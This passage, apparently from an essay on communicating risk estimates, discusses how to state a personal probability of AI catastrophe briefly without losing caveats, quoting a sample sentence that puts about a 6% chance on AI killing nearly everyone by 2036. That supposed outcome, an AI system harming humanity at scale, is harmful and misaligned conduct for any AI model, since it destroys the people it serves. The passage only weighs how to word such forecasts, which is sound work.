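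The whole form is too long for a newspaper to print. Valentine warns that people who quote the number often drop even a one-sentence explanation, and the alternatives he lists also lose information. "A small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate, a survey's median isn't the speaker's own view, and declining to give a number conveys almost nothing. Nadia's best short version puts the caveat, the outcome and the date in the same sentence as the number: "My guess is that there's about a 6% chance of AI killing nearly everyone by the end of 2036, but a good argument could move me to 3% or 10%."
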